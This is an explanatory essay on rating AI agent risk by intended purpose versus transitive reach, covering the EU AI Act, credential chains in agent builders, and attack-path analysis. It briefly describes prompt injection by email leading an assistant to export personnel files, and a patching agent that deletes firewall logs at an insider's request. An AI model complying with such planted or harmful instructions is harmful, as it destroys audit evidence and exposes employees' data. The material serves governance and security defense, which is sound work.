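# Rating the risk of deployed AI agents by what they can reach

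## Two ways to rate an AI agent: its purpose and its reach

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Companies that use agents, and governments that regulate them, need to rate how much harm a particular agent could do, because the rating determines how much testing and human oversight the agent gets. One method rates the agent by its intended purpose, which is the use that its provider (the party that develops it and offers it under its own name) states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Another method rates the agent by its reach, meaning everything it can affect through its tools, the accounts it works under and the systems behind those accounts. Security teams have for years asked the same question about human intruders when they work out what else someone could get to by stealing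 a particular account.

A 400-person firm might use an AI assistant to summarise meetings and draft follow-up emails. The assistant has access to a calendar, a mailbox, the firm's shared files, and an automated workflow that a colleague built. Anyone who rates it by its purpose will put it near the bottom of the risk scale. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses almost the same example to illustrate low impact. It contrasts an agent that summarises internal meetings with one that executes financial transactions, where an error would cost far more.

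The workflow, however, runs under the colleague's own account, and the colleague administers the HR system. This gives the note-taking tool a possible route to every employee's personnel file. Nobody did anything unusual to create that route, since the colleague needs HR access for work, the workflow had to run under some account, and the assistant depends on the workflow.

### From a tool call to a change in another system

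The core of such an agent is a language model, which by itself only produces text. Developers give it instructions that set its role, tools that let its text trigger events elsewhere, and often a memory. When the assistant needs Tuesday's appointments, the model writes the name of the calendar tool and the details of the request. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and sends a request to the calendar system over an integration, a standing connection that lets an agent use another system.

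The request carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a particular identity. An identity is a human or machine account. Before responding, the calendar system looks up the account's permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a specific operation or access that a policy allows. If the account has the right permission, the calendar system carries out the request and returns the appointments to the model as more text, which the model uses to choose its next step.

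The agent's purpose plays no part in this sequence unless someone has written a condition about it into the rules. The calendar system receives an identity and a request, and it runs the same check whether the request is part of a meeting summary or some other task. A list of an agent's tools is also a poor guide to what the agent may do because, as Zhou and Zhang put it, the list shows which tools the agent can call, while authorization governs what it may do with them.

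So it matters a great deal whose identity the agent uses. It might have its own account, borrow the permissions of its current user, or run on a third person's account. According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), teams consistently fail to answer this question cleanly, then face it again during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

The third-person case arises easily in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's own product for building agents. The person who builds an agent (the "maker") can add a tool or workflow that signs in with the maker's credentials, so everyone who later uses the agent works through the maker's account. Microsoft warns in its documentation that users might then retrieve information or perform actions that are open only to the maker. This option is on by default. Administrators can turn it off, but then every tool call needs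 a live user who has signed in, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. If the meeting assistant starts by itself when a meeting ends, the firm cannot turn the option off to close the route to the HR system and still keep the assistant as it is.

### Direct and transitive reach

Direct reach is what an agent can affect in one step with the tools and permissions it was given. The meeting assistant can read the calendar, use the mailbox, open the shared files and start the workflow. Even direct reach can exceed what the agent's purpose requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the similar examples of a calendar bot with access to all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Six agencies from five countries wrote the guidance, and one of them, the American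 cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May.

Direct reach also determines which irreversible actions an agent can take. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, attributes past accidents to the agents having tools to send emails, execute code and modify databases.

Transitive reach, or simply reach, is everything an agent can affect through any chain of steps. The meeting assistant's chain runs through the workflow and the colleague's account to the HR system, and then to whatever the HR system controls. The assistant's settings page lists four tools, but not the HR system.

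The most common reason for the gap is a change of identity partway along the chain. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, works through a case similar to the meeting assistant. An employee with few permissions is allowed to use an agent. The agent's maker deliberately set up its connection with the maker's own credentials, and has a legitimate need for access to some sensitive cloud resources. Each of these arrangements would pass a review, but together they let the employee act on resources that the employee's own account could never open. In longer chains, an agent can start a workflow that starts another workflow, which uses its own connections, and by then the original user may no longer figure in the authorization decision at all. In Shamir's most extreme case, the agent is public and requires no sign-in, so a stranger with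 the link can act through an employee's account. Shamir's employer, SpecterOps, sells software that finds such routes, which is a reason to read the paper's urgency with some care, but Microsoft's documentation describes the same underlying behaviour.

An agent's reach can also grow while its identity stays the same. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each integration may look low-risk on its own, but together they let the agent correlate data across the systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. The meeting assistant can open a confidential draft in the shared files and can also send mail, a combination that whoever approved the file access probably did not consider.

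Some actions open up new access. IMDA includes a case study from Dayos, an automation company that handed its internal IT requests to an agent and scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. Password resets and access requests fell into the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, which the agent handles with no engineer involved and an audit every two weeks. That is sensible if each action is judged alone, since an administrator can reverse a password reset in a minute. But a reset is also a way into an account, and what someone can reach through it depends on whose account it is. Unless another control limits whose passwords the agent may reset, scoring the reset alone leaves out most of what it could lead to.

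*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* offers a compact notation for all this. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as

A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the agent runs, and P the authority and privileges available to it. Risk arises when P holds more authority than the task requires and the excess spreads through calls to T, particularly when untrusted input influences those calls. Some of it arises even when the agent works as intended. Two firms could buy the identical meeting assistant, with the same M, T and E and the same sales brochure. In one of them the workflow runs under an account that can only create calendar entries, and in the other it runs under an HR administrator's. The two assistants have the same purpose and differ only in P.

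The assistant can't necessarily do everything the colleague can. A workflow with fixed steps, such as one that only posts a list of action items, passes on very little of its owner's authority. A workflow passes on much more if it accepts free-form requests or if other people can edit it. Similarly, Shamir points out that a co-author may be able to rewrite an agent's instructions while the agent keeps using someone else's credentials. Rating the assistant as if it had all the colleague's powers would therefore be too high for many real workflows, but rating it on its four tools alone would always miss the HR system.

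### Purpose, reach and propensity

People who call an agent "risky" may be referring to its purpose, what it can affect, or its propensity, which is the likelihood that it takes a harmful action it is able to take.

An example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance shows the difference between an agent's purpose, its reach and its behaviour. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Its purpose was harmless, but its reach allowed it to delete the logs, and it went along with the request. The agencies put this example under "behaviour risks" and cover excessive permissions separately under "privilege risks", although the example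 involves both.

Watching an agent work reveals something about its propensity but very little about its reach. Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal run can leave excessive access unused, and argue that an evaluation should examine both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. The meeting assistant could summarise meetings for a year without accessing a personnel file, and its logs might look the same whether or not it had a route to the HR system. A long reach is also no evidence that an agent behaves badly.

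An agent's propensity to misbehave also depends on what it is connected to, so it can differ from one firm to the next. The assistant reads a mailbox, and anyone can send mail to it. An outsider can therefore try to make a well-behaved agent do something harmful through prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and it lists access to external systems under both, because such access increases the damage an agent can do and also exposes the agent to manipulation. A rating that multiplied a reach score by a propensity score as if they were independent would miss this connection.

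*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws similar distinctions for a much larger worry, the loss of human control over advanced AI. It calls a system's capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors. The "extrinsic" factors are the deployment context (the intended use and the environment the system works in), the affordances (the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world), and the permissions to use those affordances. The paper concentrates on the extrinsic factors, arguing that current understanding of the intrinsic ones is too limited. This practical argument also applies to office software. A firm can look up what its meeting assistant is for and which accounts its tools use, but it has to run experiments to find out how the assistant would respond to a cleverly worded email.

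The scheme also separates capability, the skill to carry out an action, from the willingness to do it. An agent that has a route to the HR system but can't find it is less dangerous when acting on its own. This limit offers little protection once an intruder controls the agent, because the intruder can supply the missing skill.

### The question and the main answers

Should an agent's risk rating rest on its purpose, on its reach, or on both?

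The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, is the leading example of rating by purpose. A provider can state a purpose before the first sale, and the statement holds for every customer. But the provider of the meeting assistant cannot know what a colleague at one customer's office will later connect to it.

Identity-security specialists such as Shamir favour rating by reach. Shamir argues that knowing who owns an agent, which model it uses and which connections it has does not reveal what an attacker could get to. The six cyber agencies lean the same way, writing that agents' privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce", but they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is a test of purpose. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a framework for governing agents,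 calls systems with more capabilities inherently riskier. By capabilities it means the actions a system can execute over the tools and resources it can access, which is closer to direct reach than to transitive reach.

IMDA considers both purpose and reach, as do Stix and colleagues, who include intended use, affordances and permissions. IMDA's list of factors that raise the impact of a failure includes the domain and use case, access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether those actions can be reversed. The meeting assistant would score low on the use case. Its score on sensitive data depends on whether the assessor knows whose account the workflow runs under, because someone who checks only the permissions of the assistant's own account will find nothing about HR.

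## How the EU AI Act rates an agent by its intended purpose

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by the purpose their providers intend for them. Someone rating the meeting assistant under the Act therefore doesn't need to know whose account the workflow uses. An assistant that summarises meetings and drafts emails gets the same rating whether it can open one calendar or every personnel file in the firm.

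The rating matters because most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*. The provider of such a system must run a risk-management process, meet requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and put the system through a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for checking a product against the law before it goes on sale. Deployers, the parties that use the system professionally, also have duties. Below that level, the main duty is transparency, which means making sure people know they are dealing with an AI and putting a machine-readable mark on generated content. Many systems carry no duties, but a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, are illegal whatever the system's rating.

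None of the high-risk rules apply yet, so there are no enforcement decisions or court rulings on high-risk agents, and any classification of an agent is an interpretation of the Act's text. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

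### A law with no category for agents

The Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers this deliberate, since a definition based on what a system does will outlast any particular way of building one. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A language model that calls tools easily meets this definition.

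The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer from its help desk for firms applying the law. The ordinary rules for AI systems and AI models cover agents, which are not a separate category. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Under the ordinary rules, an assessor first establishes the agent's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its setting and conditions, as described in the provider's own documents. The assessor therefore determines the meeting assistant's purpose from its manual and brochure, not from the customer's account settings.

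The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed guide to applying this definition. By late November 2026 the Commission had not adopted a final version. The final version will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

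Article 3(13) adds a second term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Including other systems brings the definition close to the idea of reach, and a provider who took it seriously would have to consider what customers might connect to the system. But the duty to assess foreseeable misuse is part of Article 9's risk management requirements for high-risk systems, so it does not apply to providers of other systems.

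Some readers of the Act give foreseeable use more weight. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues told agent providers to ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission took a narrower view in a draft that May, writing that a system "cannot be classified as high-risk" on the basis of the list if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. Under the draft, foreseeability affects the classification mainly when the provider has described the purpose very broadly.

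### The routes to a high-risk rating

Under Article 6(1), an AI system can be high-risk because of product safety law, which is one of the Act's routes to that rating. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The laws in Annex I cover medical devices, machinery and civil aviation, among other things. Few office agents will meet these conditions, but some clinical agents may. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data, which falls under this rule if its purpose meets the definition of a medical device.

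The other route, in Article 6(2), is a list of uses in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, such as credit and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system has to match one of the specific uses within an area, and the list of uses is exhaustive. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it under certain conditions.

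In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under this list. A provider therefore cannot lower the rating by having a human approve every output. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so adding it does not take a system out of the category.

Because the rating depends on intended use, nobody needs to have used the system yet. Under paragraph 78, the provider assesses the intended use before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. That timing is sensible for an ordinary product, but an agent may be rated before there is a customer account for it to work under, a workflow for it to start, or a colleague to build that workflow.

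### The exemption for minor tasks

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still avoid the high-risk rating through Article 6(3), if the system does one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
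- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

Such systems typically do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, reliability, health or other personal aspects.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products) can re-examine the decision and fine a provider who misclassified a system to get around the rules.

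Once an agent is exempt, its access is not assessed further. The European Commission accepts that some risks may remain when a system meets one of the conditions, but there is "no separate or independent assessment" of them. An agent that sorts job applications by department could do so through an account with permission to delete the whole applicant database, and checking the agent against the four conditions would not reveal that permission.

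### The meeting assistant and a CV-ranking agent

The meeting assistant is not high-risk, because it is not a medical device or a piece of machinery, and Annex III has no entry for summarising meetings or drafting follow-up emails. Nannini and colleagues consider a nearly identical case, an agent that summarises meeting notes, and conclude that it triggers only the AI Act's transparency duties. The assistant's route to the HR system does not affect this classification, but the provider's advertising could. If the provider advertised that the assistant scores how much each employee contributes in meetings, it would be a tool for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, which point 4(b) of Annex III covers.

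Suppose the same 400-person firm buys a second agent to help with hiring. It reads the applications in one folder, compares them with the job description and produces a ranked list for the recruiter. It has read-only access to that folder and no other permissions, so it can't send an email, change a record or start a workflow. An intruder who took it over could read some CVs and tamper with the ranking.

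This agent is high-risk because point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission discusses a very similar tool, which compares CVs with job descriptions and returns the "top 5 candidates". That tool is high-risk even though recruiters are free to overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. The exemption does not apply, since ranking people is a value judgement and not a clerical task, and evaluating them from their personal data will normally count as profiling.

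The same part of the draft contains other hiring tools that need more access than the ranker and get a lower rating.

| Agent | What it can access | Rating under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking agent | Reads one folder of applications | High-risk |
| CV organiser | Reads CVs and files the information in a database that recruiters search | Exempt, as a clearly limited task |
| Interview scheduler | Uses the company's calendars, sends reminders, handles candidates' requests for sign-language interpreters and other accommodations | Exempt, as pure logistics |
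| Meeting assistant | Calendar, mailbox, shared files and a workflow that runs under an HR administrator's account | Not a listed use |

The ranker has the highest rating but the least access. The organiser writes to a database that the ranker could not access, and the scheduler receives details of candidates' disabilities that a CV may leave out.

### Why a read-only agent can deserve the higher rating

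A defender of rating by purpose would say that everything in that table is correct. A candidate the ranker places fortieth out of fifty will probably never get an interview. If the ranker systematically marks down women or people with disabilities, it will do so in every firm that buys it, and the candidates will have no way of noticing. It can do all of this damage with read-only access to one folder. The Commission justifies the strict treatment of recruitment on the grounds that it is the main entry point into the labour market, where employers hold most of the power and information.

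The CV ranker's purpose reveals a risk that its reach does not. The agent does harm by influencing the recruiter's judgement, and its permissions and credentials don't show how much the recruiter trusts its list. Someone mapping the agent's reach could add an entry for its influence on hiring decisions, but they would only know to add it by asking what the list is for. A rating based only on technical access would put the CV ranker near the bottom, however biased it was.

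There are also practical arguments for rating by intended purpose. One assessment before the first sale can cover the whole market. Most providers can quickly learn from a fixed list of uses that they have no high-risk duties, and an authority can check a classification by reading documents. Rating by reach would require a separate assessment at every customer, by someone with enough access to see how the customer's accounts and workflows fit together, and small firms would struggle to do even one.

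The CV ranker shows that a system with very little access can still be dangerous, but not that a system with a harmless purpose is safe whatever it can access. The main objections to the Act's approach concern agents with a harmless purpose but broad access.

### Agents that do many things

Some agents have no particular purpose to assess. *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026) argues that an agent's value lies in its generality. A provider could declare the purpose to be "helping users", but that is too broad to assess for risk, and any purpose narrow enough to assess would misdescribe the product.

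Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A provider whose advertising shows the agent screening job applicants can't avoid this classification just by excluding that use in its terms of service. If the meeting assistant's provider had sold it for any office task, with no limits, it could well have been in the same category as the CV ranker.

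This stops a provider from avoiding the list by describing its product too vaguely to match anything on it. Read literally, the paragraph would also make many general assistants high-risk by default, including ones that can access very little.

Providers will presumably respond by writing exclusions. Nannini and colleagues see two options for a company that offers a general agent platform. It can restrict the intended purpose, both contractually and technically, or it can build the platform to meet the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. Under paragraph 12, any limits should be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials, but the paragraph does not mention technical enforcement. The provider of the meeting assistant could therefore keep its rating by stating everywhere that the product is not for recruitment, staff appraisal, credit or any other listed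 use, even though the assistant would still have the same route to the HR system.

Part of Faroldi's objection also still holds. Paragraph 12 settles which category a general agent belongs to, but the provider of a high-risk system must then identify the risks that arise from its purpose. When that purpose is practically anything, classifying the agent as high-risk does little to narrow down which risks the provider should look for.

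### Agents that choose their own steps

An agent chooses its tools as it works, so the provider may not know in advance what sequence of actions a task will lead to. Faroldi uses the term "compositional capability" for an agent's ability to chain actions in ways that no developer anticipated. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue that oversight has to shift to the orchestration layer, the part of a system that splits up a task and coordinates the agents working on it. They locate the danger in agents' access to other systems, and mention financial transactions, electricity grids and control over who gets information.

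Paragraph 75 of the draft addresses some of this by explicitly covering agents that coordinate through linked actions. A firm could split the CV ranker into three agents, one that extracts skills from each CV, one that compares them with the job description and one that sorts the results. On its own, the extracting agent might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. But the European Commission would treat the three as a single AI system, because their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and that system would be high-risk.

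However, it covers them only if the linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The meeting assistant, the workflow and the HR administrator's account also form a chain, but nobody intends the chain for anything on the list, and the provider doesn't know it exists. If an outsider emailed the assistant a planted instruction and it exported the personnel files, the export wouldn't involve a decision about an individual either. EU data protection law would apply to the leak, but the AI Act would not have given anyone a reason to look for the route beforehand.

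The electricity grid example shows the same gap. Annex III includes uses in the supply of electricity, so an agent intended to run part of a grid may well be high-risk. An agent intended to write maintenance reports is unlikely to be high-risk, even if it works under an engineer's account that can also change the grid's settings.

In paragraph 90 of the draft, the European Commission writes that a system loses its exemption if it belongs to a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", but does not repeat the condition that the whole must serve a high-risk purpose. It refers the reader to paragraph 72, which covers a different subject, so it probably means paragraph 75, which contains that condition. If the final version keeps this wording and authorities apply it literally, an interview scheduler could lose its exemption merely because it is part of an agent. The exemption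 would then depend on how someone built the system, which the Act was designed to avoid.

### Integrations added after the sale

Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act assumes that a system's boundaries can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that it is clear who is responsible for what. They think these assumptions may hold for conventional AI but become unreliable with agents.

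In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. In the first month it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its purpose was identical in both places. This was only one system, and a playful one, and the losses were trivial, but it illustrates how little the next customer may be able to infer from a good result in one office.

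Faroldi's proposal for agents in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to a test environment, takes account of this. One version measures risk by how likely the agent is to violate a list of constraints it must respect. The result applies to the agent and its environment together, so the same agent can be low-risk in one firm and high-risk in another. Faroldi doubts that anyone can calculate this risk for a truly general agent.

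The Act deals with later changes mainly through Article 25(1), under which someone other than the original provider can take on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's summary, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

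None of these fits the meeting assistant. The firm did not rebrand it. It was not high-risk to begin with, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply, however large the change. The colleague who built the workflow did not change the assistant's purpose. It still summarises meetings and drafts emails, although it can now also reach the HR system. The substantial modification rule might apply to the CV ranker, which is already high-risk, if the firm gave it a mailbox.

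Article 25 works better when the use changes. If the firm decided to use the meeting assistant to assess candidates from recordings of their job interviews, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that would be heavy for a company of 400 people. It is less clear whether a single recruiter would change the system's intended purpose by asking the assistant, after a round of interviews, which candidate did best. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clear this up.

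Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the provider knows how the assistant works but can't see the customer's workflows, while the customer can see the workflows but may know little about the assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen this existing imbalance of information. In the example, only the colleague who built the workflow knows that it runs under an HR administrator's account, and the Act gives that colleague no reason to tell anyone.

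### An inventory of actions and connected systems

Nannini and colleagues accept the Act's classification by use, but their advice to providers starts with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. They call this the "foundational compliance task". They illustrate it with nine common types of agent, listing what each one does, which systems it depends on and which laws apply as a result.

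Much of the value of an inventory of connected systems is that it helps a provider find obligations under laws other than the AI Act. An agent that looks up a customer's order history handles personal data, so data protection law applies. If it can issue refunds through a payment gateway, payment services law may also apply. If it publishes posts on a platform, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may apply too. A provider who looked only at the agent's stated purpose could easily miss some of these obligations.

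They also suggest using the inventory while the agent is running. Each action would belong to a type of decision, each type of decision to a business process, and each process to a field such as recruitment or finance. When the agent proposes an action, software could look up the risks attached to it, combine them with current information such as the model's confidence, and determine how much human oversight the action needs. This would partly answer the objection that agents choose their steps as they go, because the software would check each action when the agent proposes it.

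An inventory like this is about as close as compliance with the Act comes to examining an agent's reach, but it does not set the risk level. Nannini and colleagues are clear that an agent's high-risk status depends on the domain it is used in. The inventory is also limited to the systems the provider knows about. For the meeting assistant, the provider could list the calendar, the mailbox, the shared files and "workflows built by the customer", but only the customer could add the HR system.

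The provider of an agent that isn't high-risk also has less reason to manage its privileges. Nannini and colleagues derive a duty to do so from the Act's cybersecurity requirements, which apply only to high-risk systems. Those requirements would bind the provider of the CV ranker, which can read one folder, but not the provider of the meeting assistant.

### Autonomy and tool use in the rules for models

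The Act does consider autonomy and tool use in one place, its separate rules for general-purpose AI models. These are the large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on which most agents run. All providers of these models must supply technical documentation and comply with copyright law. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act applies this label to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and the European Commission can designate others. The Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when it makes such a designation, under point (e) of Annex XIII.

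Hacker and Holweg explain that the original framework assumed systems have an intended purpose, so it could not accommodate models with no predetermined use. Lawmakers added these rules to rate such models on other grounds. That precedent weakens any claim that a European risk rating has to rest on purpose alone.

A designation concerns what a model can do with tools in general, so it rates capability rather than reach. A model by itself has no mailbox or account. Under the Act it has no deployer either, because only a system can have one. If two firms' meeting assistants used the same model, the model's designation would be the same for both, even if only one assistant could reach the HR system. The Act's definition of systemic risk does use the word "reach", but there it refers to a model's impact on the EU market.

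Faroldi finds a similar mismatch in the code of practice that model providers can follow to show compliance. Its list of sources of systemic risk includes the ability to operate autonomously, plan far ahead and evade human oversight. Its remedies include cleaning the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Faroldi considers these suited to a tool that answers a prompt and stops, but insufficient for an agent, which can cause harm through a long series of individually harmless actions. The company that supplies the model is also responsible for all of these measures, and it has no way of knowing that an assistant in somebody's office can start a workflow under an HR administrator's account.

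## How attack-path analysis works in identity security

Company networks contained routes like the one from the meeting assistant to the HR system long before anyone connected an AI agent to them. Security teams look for such routes with attack-path analysis. They map which accounts and machines can control which others, then search the map for attack paths, which are chains of steps from a starting point to something worth protecting. The method belongs to identity security, the branch of computer security that deals with accounts and what they can access.

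Suppose the 400-person firm uses no AI and manages its accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service for Windows networks. Most large enterprises also use Active Directory, according to Ngo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*. Whoever controls the directory can reset any password and change any permission in the firm. An ordinary salesperson's account is four steps away from controlling the directory.

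| Step | Why the firm allows it |
|---|---|
| The salesperson belongs to the sales reporting group | All 30 salespeople need the reports |
| The group has administrator rights on the reporting server | The reporting tool didn't run properly without them |
| A directory administrator logs in to that server | The server needs an update |
| The administrator's account controls the directory | Somebody's account has to |

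The administrator's login creates the danger. After a person logs in, the computer keeps a credential in memory so that it doesn't have to ask for the password before every request. Anyone with administrator rights on that computer can copy the credential and act as that person. An intruder who tricks one salesperson into revealing a password can therefore take over the server, wait for the administrator to log in, and use the administrator's credential to take over the directory. The attack doesn't require a software flaw. Someone reviewing permissions one at a time might question the group's rights on the server, but would have no reason to connect them with the directory.

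### From software flaws to logged-in users

The first maps of this kind were about software flaws. In the 1990s, scanning tools checked each machine against a list of known weaknesses but did not show how an intruder could combine them. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) proposed a system to work out the combinations automatically. It would build an attack graph from a library of known attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. Each node in the graph is a stage of an attack (which machines the intruder has, and with what level of access), and each edge is an action that leads to the next stage. Any path through the graph is a possible attack, including combinations that nobody has seen before.

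Security specialists were still drawing attack graphs by hand a few years later, which is impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues automated the process in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reproduce in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state, and modified it to return every route to that state instead of just one. In their test network, an intruder had four kinds of attack available against two machines. Three of the four were indispensable, so a defender could stop the intruder by preventing any one of those three.

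However, the method slowed sharply as the network grew. Building the graph for the small network took about five seconds. When the researchers added two machines, four more kinds of attack and more vulnerabilities, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. It grew so much because each node described the state of the whole network, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the network's size.

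*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoids most of this work by assuming that an intruder never loses access already gained. The order of the steps then hardly matters, and the software only has to accumulate facts about what the intruder can do, which it derives from 24 general rules. Under one of these rules, roughly, an attacker can run code on a machine if they can connect to a program there that has a flaw outsiders can exploit. The analysis took 15.8 seconds for a simulated network of 2,000 machines.

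MulVAL was also tested on a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws. The path analysis showed that only one gave an outsider a path to users' files, which a list of flaws would not have shown. The administrators fixed that one. They could leave the other three, which only someone already on the machine could exploit, and avoid restarting computers that had been running for months.

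*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) moved the focus from flaws to identities. It studied what it called the identity snowball attack, in which an intruder takes over one computer, uses the accounts logged in there to take over more computers, and repeats the process from those. The salesperson's chain is a short example. To find such chains, the researchers built what was in effect an access graph, a map whose nodes are identities and resources and whose edges show that one can use, control or act as another. In 2009 they knew of no snowball attack on the internal network of a large enterprise. By 2025 there were real cases. A SpecterOps white paper (2025) describes one in which intruders called Storm-0501 repeatedly stole credentials and moved between machines until they controlled a company's directory, then used weaknesses in the accounts that synchronise the directory with Microsoft's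 cloud to get into the cloud as well.

BloodHound, a free tool that appeared in 2016, made attack-path analysis common. According to SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), Andy Robbins, Will Schroeder and Rohan Vazarkar originally built it for their own work as attackers hired to test companies' defences. DEF CON's *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), which announced the talk introducing the tool, describes how testers had previously gathered credentials, checked what those credentials opened, moved on and repeated the process. They could see the whole path only at the end, and might have missed a shorter one. As Robbins explains the underlying idea, if Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator on Mary's, then Bob is effectively an administrator on Mary's, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

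### From configuration data to a list of repairs

Attack-path analysis starts with collecting data on who has access to what. Dunagan and colleagues took a record of which accounts had logged in on which machines from the central login server, and scanned every machine to find who had administrator rights there. They then used network logs to match the addresses in one source to the machine names in the other. The combined data is sensitive because an intruder could use it to plan an attack, so they analysed only one organisation in detail.

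The software then turns each fact into a typed edge, meaning an edge labelled with the kind of control it represents. Dunagan and colleagues used four types:

- from a machine to an account that logs in there
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine it administers

The edges have a direction, so one runs from the salesperson's account to the group but not back. BloodHound's design page (2016) lists almost the same types of nodes and edges. Its nodes are users, groups, computers and domains (the separately administered parts of a directory), and its edges represent local administrator rights, group memberships and login sessions. The edge labels matter for repairs because a group membership and a login need different fixes. Later versions of BloodHound cover many more relationships, and the extension Shamir describes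 adds AI agents.

Defenders must next mark the assets that most need protecting. In Active Directory, they usually sort accounts and machines into tiers by privilege. The top tier, Tier 0, contains the assets that control everything else, such as the directory and its administrators' accounts. Ngo explains that in a well-configured network, control runs only from higher tiers to lower ones. An administrator who logs in to a lower-tier machine creates an edge in the wrong direction, as happened on the reporting server.

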